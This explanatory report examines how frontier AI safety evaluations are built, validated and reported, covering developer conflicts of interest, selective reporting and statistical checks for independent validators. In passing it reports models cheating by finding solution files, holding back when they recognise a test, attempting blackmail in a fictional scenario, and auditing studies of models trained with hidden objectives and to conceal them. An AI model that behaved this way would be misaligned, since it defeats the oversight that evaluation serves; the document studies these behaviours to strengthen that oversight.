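# Closing the independence gap in frontier AI evaluation: independent validation, pre-registration and accredited audits

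## What is the independence gap in testing frontier AI models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The companies that develop these models test them, mostly before release, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They increasingly also test for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. Each test, called an evaluation, consists of a set of tasks for the model and a method for scoring its responses. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to add first.

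The company that makes a model often also writes its tests, runs them, scores them and reports the results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, on the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Developers have decent reasons to test their own models. They know the models best, can use the most computing power for testing, and hold details that would help an attacker if leaked. But they also have products to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside testers mostly escape that pressure, but they usually have much less access to the model.

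### The steps of an evaluation

It helps to follow one evaluation from start to finish. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a criminal with little training break into the control systems of a town's water supply. (The case and all its numbers are imaginary.)

Someone has to choose which risk to test, such as an attack on water systems rather than hospital records, and outline how the harm would happen. For example, an attacker might find a software flaw, get into the network, and move through it to the machine that runs the pumps.

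The evaluation population is the full set of tasks, prompts, scenarios or simulated users that a test can draw on, together with the rule for drawing from it. Suppose the team writes 2,000 practice intrusions. In 1,000 of them the model must find a single flaw in a single program, in 600 it must chain several flaws together, and in 400 it must get all the way from the public internet to the pumps. If the model would solve 60% of the single-flaw tasks, 20% of the chained ones and 5% of the full break-ins, it would solve 740 of the 2,000, or 37%. A team member then reasonably argues that finding one flaw is not yet an attack, and the team drops the single-flaw tasks. The same model would now solve 140 of the remaining 1,000, or 14%.

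Running every task is expensive, so the team samples 100. If it picks them at random, a true rate of 14% will usually be measured as between about 8% and 20%, but if it picks them by hand, the measured rate could be almost anything.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It can greatly change test results. For example, if a model solves a task on one try in twenty, and the tries are independent, ten tries will produce at least one success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A real attacker can try again, so a tester who allows only one attempt may badly understate the danger. Testers can also overstate what a model can do by adjusting their prompts to fit the questions they will report on. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation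 and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells testers to tune on one set of tasks and report on another. It lists failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

To run the test, the team then has to decide which version of the model to use, whether to switch the safeguards off, and whether to allow internet access. Models sometimes cheat by looking up the answers or finding a solution file left in the test environment.

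Scoring is easy when a script can check the outcome, such as whether pumps carried out a command. Scoring partial progress requires a judge, often another language model. The International Network advises comparing the judge's scores with those of human scorers on a representative sample.

The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. If the developer has said that 20% triggers extra safeguards, a score of 14% passes and 37% fails. Developers rarely commit to a number. More often they use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and eight got 10% or less for stating capability thresholds as quantities.

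The last step is reporting, typically in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model. In our example, the card might report only that the model did not reach the threshold for cyber risk, and a reader could not know about the 1,000 discarded tasks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a fuller reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts.

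The imaginary result depended on the choice of population and threshold. The International Network's advice excludes how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. It covers the steps in between in detail, and those are also the steps a developer can most easily hand to someone else.

### Who controls each step

The builder is the party that writes or selects the evaluation population and its scoring rules. The validator is the party that checks whether the population, scoring and conclusion support the claim based on them. The table shows who would control the water test under three arrangements.

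| Step | Developer does everything | Contractor runs the developer's test | Outsider builds and checks its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Developer | Developer | Outsider |
| Building the population | Developer | Developer | Outsider |
| Sampling | Developer | Contractor, by the developer's rule | Outsider |
| Elicitation | Developer | Contractor, with the tools and budget the developer allows | Outsider, as far as its access reaches |
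| Running | Developer | Contractor | Outsider, usually on the developer's servers |
| Scoring | Developer | Contractor, by the developer's rules | Outsider |
| Setting the threshold | Developer | Developer | Outsider for its own conclusion, developer for the release |
| Reporting | Developer | Developer, unless the contract lets the contractor publish | Outsider, if the contract allows it |

A contractor could do flawless work here and honestly report 14%. The developer could truthfully say that an outside firm had tested the model, even though no outsider had reviewed the decision that lowered the figure from 37%.

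When an outside evaluator builds its own test, the developer no longer writes the questions, but the same party still builds and validates the test. If a bug makes half of the test's simulated intrusions unsolvable, the model will look safer than it is, and no one other than the evaluator is responsible for finding the bug.

The phrase "independence gap" has no settled source. Here it means the difference between how people check evaluations now and having them checked by validators who don't depend on the evaluation's builder or the model's developer. Closing the gap would not by itself make the tests good, since an independent validator may still know little about the subject being tested, such as water systems.

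### Independence of money, method, access and publication

A validator can depend on a developer in several ways, and it is common to be free of one and stuck in another.

Financial independence means the tester's income does not depend on pleasing the company it tests. Independence of method means the tester chooses the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists independence of method among the things third-party assessment can add. Independence of access means the tester can see what it needs, and the developer cannot withdraw that access because it dislikes the findings. Independence of publication means the tester can report its findings without the developer's permission.

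A university group that tests a public chatbot on its own grant chooses its own method and can publish freely, but it has only the access any customer has. A paid contractor may have extensive access but use the client's method and publish nothing. A charity-funded non-profit with early access to a model takes no fee, but it depends on the developer for access to the next one. Government institutes are publicly funded and have had some of the deepest access so far, but they got it through cooperation with the developers.

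*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) divides current engagements into those a company opts into and those it commissions and pays for, and finds that the company controls the terms of both. Removing the fee would therefore remove only part of evaluators' dependence on the company.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the testing arrangement as well as the evaluator. Its questions include who defines the tasks and scoring, who controls computing power and model access, how long that access lasts, and whether participants can publish and repeat the work. One of its cases is Kenya's part in a joint government test of AI agents. Kenya got access through the exercise itself, and the public record does not give the length of that access or the terms for renewing it. A government can therefore take part in a test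 without being able to continue testing afterwards.

General risk-management standards call for independent review, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they give limited guidance on how to secure it. Independent review is harder to secure for frontier AI because the tests are expensive and complex, and often require privileged access to the system.

### Four levels of access

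Brundage and colleagues sort access into four types:

- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to the system and study the outputs.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering) or the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- White-box access adds the model's full internal activity, its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training has set.
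- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, internal documents, the ability to fine-tune, and "helpful-only" versions that have fewer safeguards.

White-box access includes gray-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, and a tester can have some of it without seeing the weights.

In the water test, a black-box tester might see the model fail at a break-in without knowing why. The chain of thought might show that the model had recognised the test and held back. A helpful-only version would help distinguish inability from refusal, and checking the training data could show whether it included the answers.

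### Current practice

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing at the turn of 2026. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few got access before launch, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Testing seldom lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Developers and testers negotiated each contract separately and kept it confidential, so regulators and the public could rarely see what a tester was allowed to examine or publish. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them.

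Testers also faced smaller obstacles, including very low limits on how many queries they could send. Developers updated models during a test, which invalidated earlier results, or swapped in weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. Companies often declined to guarantee that they would not train on the test material. In the water example, such training could spoil the tasks for every later model.

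All this depends on goodwill, because developers take part voluntarily. An evaluator that wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. The evaluators are also small, and by the paper's estimate only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has over 100 technical staff, while the non-profit METR has between 21 and 50.

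Several of the paper's authors work at testing organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and they relied on their own experience where no published source existed. They know about contracts that few others can read, but they also have an interest in the growth of outside testing. Their findings on access and time are fairly concrete. Their concern that evaluators soften their conclusions has weaker support, because they describe an incentive to do so but document no case of it happening. Testing under these conditions has still been useful. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. However, the authors place the best current work at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose for grading how much confidence an audit can give.

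The companies promise little more in their own policies. The review by Stelling and colleagues, first posted in December 2025, covers twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. One of its 65 criteria is whether independent experts review a company's risk models, the step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. This is the first step of the water test, and a mistake there affects every later step. Anthropic, G42 and xAI received the highest score, 50%. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon got 25%, Microsoft got 10%, and the other five got zero. Anthropic referred to outside validation only for model security, meaning protection against theft of the model, and not for its main risk domains. All twelve companies scored zero on a separate criterion, which was a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their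 findings without interference.

These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The review also predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI, which conducted the review, discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came third overall. It published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether this affected the results.

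Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. California's governor signed further AI laws in September 2026. A compliance audit is useful, but it does not necessarily put anyone new in charge of an evaluation population.

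Also in September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This would significantly expand access, since most outside evaluators had until then never seen a developer's live internal systems. It remains a commitment by two companies, and in November *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still described independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of developers.

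## Does the result change when one party both builds and checks the test?

In the water example, dropping the single-flaw tasks cut the model's score from 37% to 14%. The person who proposed dropping them had a decent argument, and nobody lied or altered any data. Choices like this are defensible individually, but together they can make the model look better than it is.

### How an honest test can flatter a model

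Whoever runs a safety test has to decide which prompts to include, which judge scores the answers, how hard to push the model, when to stop testing and which runs to report. Each decision usually has several reasonable answers. A team that sees results before it decides may drop a batch of prompts as unrealistic because the model failed many of them, though it would have kept the same batch if the model had passed. It may also look for bugs only after a bad run, or stop testing once the numbers look fine.

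Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a population of prompts, and each test run draws 200 of those prompts at random. A run will find 10 failures on average, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error of the measured failure rate, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.54 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer runs ten equally defensible versions of the test, each with a fresh sample, and reports the one with the fewest failures. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean (it is a coincidence that the two numbers match). The developer will therefore report, on average:

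5 − (1.54 × 1.54) ≈ 2.6%

An exact calculation, using whole numbers of failures, gives 2.8%. Either way, the reported rate is little more than half the true rate, even though every run was conducted honestly.

This matters most near a threshold. If the company releases only models that fail on fewer than 4% of prompts, this model would pass about 21% of the time on a single run and about 91% of the time on the best of ten runs.

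Larger samples reduce this bias. With 2,000 prompts per run, the best of ten would average about 4.2%. But they only reduce chance variation. If one version uses a more lenient judge than another, picking the lowest score will understate the failures however many prompts the team uses. The example also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten versions that reuse the same prompts would share much of their chance variation, so picking the lowest score would lower the reported failure rate by less.

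### How much the scorer matters

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much five public benchmarks differ. The benchmarks test whether a model will help with harmful requests. All five draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree. Each has a prompt set and a scorer (a judge model with its instructions, scale and cut-off).

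The researchers paired each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers and applied all 25 combinations to 13 open-source models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so differences between scorers on a prompt set came entirely from the scoring. The table gives the results for one prompt set, from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
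|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer rather than a refusal | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy, at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

A developer could report 12% or 45% for these answers and describe its method truthfully both times.

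Across the whole study, changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in the unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. Both effects are large, but with so few models, the evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is borderline (p = 0.05), and the researchers call it suggestive. Strict scorers gave more consistent results across prompt sets. JailbreakBench's results varied by 5.6 points and StrongREJECT's by 14.2.

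The rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. With the ForbiddenQuestions scorer excluded because it marked nearly everything unsafe, Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models. Two "abliterated" models, whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse, were always among the four least safe. Ranks in the middle varied much more, across nine positions for one finance model and six for a medical model. The benchmarks also agreed more on some harms than others. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

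Choosing a favourable scorer would therefore be unlikely to make a terrible model look like the safest one, but it could easily move a middling model past a competitor. The study used small open models rather than frontier ones. It measured how much latitude testers have and provides no evidence on whether developers exploit it.

Tests of AI agents involve further choices that can change the reported result. In Tau2-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that changing the model that plays the customer can shift a score by up to 23.7 points. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 discrepancies in the rules for reporting agents' success, cost and speed, including cases where different rules give different numbers for the same output.

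### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The Decoder reported that on December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2%. A new version of the benchmark's paper thanked OpenAI for its support the same day. A later forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding.

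In January 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem set, still in preparation, whose solutions Epoch would keep. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

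Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI reportedly said FrontierMath had not guided o3's development at all. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Commenters on the post worried that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could score each experimental model on them and keep whatever changes raised the score.

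BusinessGhana reported that the released o3 scored lower when outsiders tested it. Epoch suggested in its notes on the original benchmark that OpenAI may have scored higher because it used more computing power, a different subset of the problems, or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version of o3, said the released model was a different one. So the lower score can't show whether OpenAI's access to the problems had helped.

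Epoch withheld the solutions to some problems from OpenAI, which allows a better test. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it held, its models should do worse on these problems than on the rest. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, of those whose solutions OpenAI had | Solved, of those Epoch held out |
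|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved at least once) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4 the models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what training on the solutions would produce. In Tiers 1–3 they did worse on the held-out problems. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro. But with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, only a difference of about 15 points or more would be significant, so this test could easily miss a real ten-point advantage. The test also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and it covers only models later than o3.

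A problem unrelated to funding also emerged in 2026. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. All the scores in the table come from the faulty version. Nothing suggests that the errors favoured OpenAI, and Epoch AI found them itself, but it took a year and a half.

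Epoch also promised in 2025 to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Its benchmark page now has a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. An outside organisation, LMArena, ran the test, so developers neither wrote the questions nor scored the answers. But some developers could choose which of their results became public.

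Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies tested many private versions of a model at once and published only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private entries from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. This is the same selection problem as in the best-of-ten example, except that it involves votes rather than prompts.

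To measure the effect, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

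LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gains depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It noted that the margins of error on the identical entries overlapped. It also said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test private versions, and that it had tested nine models for Cohere that year. *The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

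LMArena is probably right that the largest simulated gains are too high. But the overlapping margins don't rebut the argument, because picking the best of several entries takes advantage of differences within the margin of error. If the margin of roughly ±21 points on the identical entries is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average. That would be enough to pass several competitors until new votes removed the advantage.

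Fresh votes can't fix the problem when the tested model differs from the released one. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review and added the downloadable version of the model to its leaderboard. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

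The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Developers may still test many versions and see the scores in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, but it has not done so.

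### The case for letting developers test

Handing tests to outsiders could make the tests worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also notes that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and computing budget. In a test of dangerous capabilities, scores that are too low would make a model look safer than it is.

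A bigger problem for academic testers is that they often evaluate models that lag behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. In the median paper whose lag could be measured, the model trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch's capability index. The lag was only a third as large among papers that stated when they ran their tests, so the estimated dates for the other papers may exaggerate it. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

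Developers also publish unflattering results about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario. It has also run Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents, under six allocations of computing resources to see how much the setup alone affects the score.

These reasons support involving developers in elicitation more strongly than they support giving developers the final say. A developer advertising a model's coding ability wants a high score, but a high score for hacking could delay a launch, so the developer may not try as hard as it could to elicit that ability. When developers publish embarrassing results, that is some evidence of good faith, but readers can't know how many others stayed private. Outsiders can also use a developer's methods, as CAISI did with Z.ai's prompt.

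### Comparing developer and outside results

If developers' and outsiders' results differ only because of noise, the developer's score should be the more favourable one about half the time, and the differences should shrink as the tests get larger. Bias would consistently favour the developer, even in large tests. But better elicitation can also create a consistent difference, so a clean comparison needs the same model version, test items and settings, as well as a record of every run, including the unpublished ones.

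Several comparisons of developers' scores with independent ones exist for public capability benchmarks, and the individual scores agree fairly well. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked. Because it tested each model separately, it could have missed a small bias that the companies shared.

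*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for bias by comparing models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that frontier companies had publicly reported with those on other benchmarks. Estimated ability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, not much more than a random split of the benchmarks would produce.

Selective choice of benchmarks may still matter for particular models. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result. The model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, on the suite CAISI had committed to in advance. DeepSeek's published scores could therefore all be correct and still give too favourable a picture. For example, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA and Anthropic's Opus 4.6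 scored 91%, but they scored 44% and 60% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

The GLM-5.2 comparison was similar. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai reported no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

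CAISI isn't a neutral evaluator either. The Decoder remarked that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that CAISI's measurements show a widening gap between American and Chinese models while independent measurements show a roughly constant one. CAISI both built and ran PortBench, so its results need checking too.

Most published results don't allow a comparison between developer and outside scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and found both kinds of score for only 12. About 98% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found a third-party evaluation in only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models.

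None of these comparisons is between a developer's result and an outsider's on a safety test that decided a release. A developer and an outsider could measure bias in such tests by running the same frozen test on the same model, logging every run, and checking whether their results differ more when a score falls near the company's threshold. They could fix the analysis beforehand, as a 2026 study of scaffolds did. Assigning evaluators to companies at random would give stronger evidence, because companies couldn't pick lenient ones. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used random assignment, but nobody appears to have tried it with AI developers.

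## What would independent validation of an evaluation involve?

Running a developer's test a second time could show whether the developer reported its results accurately. But the second run would repeat any flaws in the tasks and scoring, so a validator has to examine those too. A full validation could have seven steps:

1. State the claim that the evaluation supports and the population it covers.
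2. Check whether the test items cover that population.
3. Score a sample of the answers again, without seeing the original scores, and measure the agreement.
4. Draw or write fresh items.
5. Repeat the test with the validator's own elicitation.
6. Run the test on models with known, deliberately planted properties.
7. Report only what the evidence supports.

Companies use "third-party assessment" for several kinds of work, some of which isn't validation. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own evaluation by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or tracing the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. In robustness assessments, they test the same claim with their own methods. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff. Supplementation isn't validation, because a biologist who helps write the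 test questions, for example, is helping to build the evaluation.

The Forum notes that assessors seldom rerun a whole test suite and more commonly rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum also warns that a review of methods on paper can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs.

### Stating the claim and checking coverage

Suppose the developer in the water example has now added safeguards. It writes 500 requests for help with attacking a water system, gets harmful answers to 10 of them, and reports a failure rate of 2%. Its policy allows release below 4%. (These numbers are imaginary too.)

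A validator can check a claim that specifies the users, the product and the rate of harmful answers, such as "people with little training who ask for help with cyber misuse through the public chat service get harmful answers less than 4% of the time". A claim like "the model is safe against cyber misuse" is too vague to check.

Next, the validator compares the 500 requests with the claim. Perhaps 475 are single messages, with 7 failures (1.5%), and 25 are long conversations, with 3 failures (12%). If long conversations make up 30% of real attempts, the failure rate in use would be about 4.6%, which is over the limit, rather than 2%. The 12% is a very rough estimate because it comes from only 25 conversations, so the validator would want more of them before drawing a conclusion.

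*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) gives three conditions for generalising to real use from tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. Statistical sufficiency means running enough trials to tell a real difference from noise. Distributional validity means the test inputs represent what the model will receive in use. Structural generalisation means the model passes because it avoids the harm in general, not because it has learned to refuse particular wordings.

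Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to measure how far the prompts are from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This result doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A validator of the water test would have the same difficulty estimating how many real attempts are long conversations.

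### Scoring a sample again

When failures are rare, two scorers can agree on almost everything and still disagree about all the failures. Suppose each marks 10 of the 500 answers as harmful, but they choose entirely different answers. They agree on 480 of the 500, or 96%. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%:

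(0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so these scorers have no useful agreement.

A random sample of 100 answers would include only about two of the developer's 10 failures, so the validator would learn more by rescoring all 10, plus a random 100 of the 490 answers that passed. If it confirms the 10 and finds 4 harmful answers among the 100 passes, it can estimate that the developer missed about 20 (4% of 490) and that the failure rate is about 6%. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 49, but even this imprecise estimate is enough to justify rescoring the rest.

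### Fresh items, and who is right about them

A validator can get fresh items by drawing more from the developer's population or by writing new ones. A new draw can expose a sample that the developer handpicked or tuned the model on, but not a problem with the population itself, such as the 1,000 tasks the team dropped from the original water test.

Suppose the validator writes 500 new requests, scores the answers itself and finds 30 failures. The two rates are 2% and 6%. Pooling the results gives 40 failures in 1,000, or 4%, so the standard error of the difference is:

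√(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0124

The difference of 4 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about once in 800 comparisons. So the gap probably isn't due to chance alone, but the validator changed both the items and the scorer, and these numbers aren't enough to tell how much each change contributed.

To separate them, both scorers judge both sets of answers. The table shows what four different explanations would predict.

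| Explanation | Developer's items, developer's scorer | Developer's items, validator's scorer | Validator's items, developer's scorer | Validator's items, validator's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's items were easy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| The developer's scorer was lenient | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Some of both | 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6% |
| The developer's scorer misses a kind of failure that only the new items provoke | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

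The check takes little compute because the model answers each request only once. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used the same design to compare public benchmarks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used it to study whether models can tell tests from real use. They had six models judge whether transcripts of real coding work by the same six models came from a test. Which model produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the verdicts, when ideally it would have explained none. Without the crossed design, they could have mistaken this effect for a difference between the judges.

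A crossed check shows where two parties disagree, but not which one is right. The validator's items may be unrealistically hard, or its scorer too strict. The parties then have to judge which items better represent the people and product described in the claim.

### The validator's own elicitation

The validator should change the elicitation only after the crossed check, because changing it earlier would add another possible explanation for any difference. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a validator that gets a higher score than the developer shows that the developer missed something. A lower score is weak evidence, because the validator may be worse at prompting the model.

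An expert's failure to find anything is harder to interpret. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred. The weight of that trial as evidence depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5.

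For comparison, suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. A model would have to pass about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts in a row to produce the same ninefold reduction. Skilled attackers can therefore provide much stronger evidence than a long list of prompts, but only if someone has measured their success rates on models whose properties are known. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report attackers' success rates on them.

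### Models with planted properties

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had trained into it. Anthropic later published a replica built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The planted objective was to exploit the biases of the reward model, a system that grades answers during training. Automated attacks and simple black-box methods failed to uncover it. One feature inside the model was active when the model exploited those biases, but the researchers had not run a second game and didn't know whether the feature would have led an audit team to the objective.

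In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared types of access more systematically. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation allowed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any was right.

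| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

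Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that didn't. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but hardly helped with models trained on example conversations. The investigator often had useful evidence but failed to use it, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same access. The three best tools required ways of prompting the model that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so "black-box access" can mean quite different things.

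These success rates show that a clean audit may prove little. Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, finding nothing through ordinary chat would cut the odds of a hidden behaviour by a factor of only about 1.6. With the best tool, the factor would be about 2.4. The experiment can't show how often the investigator would raise false alarms, because all 56 models had something to find.

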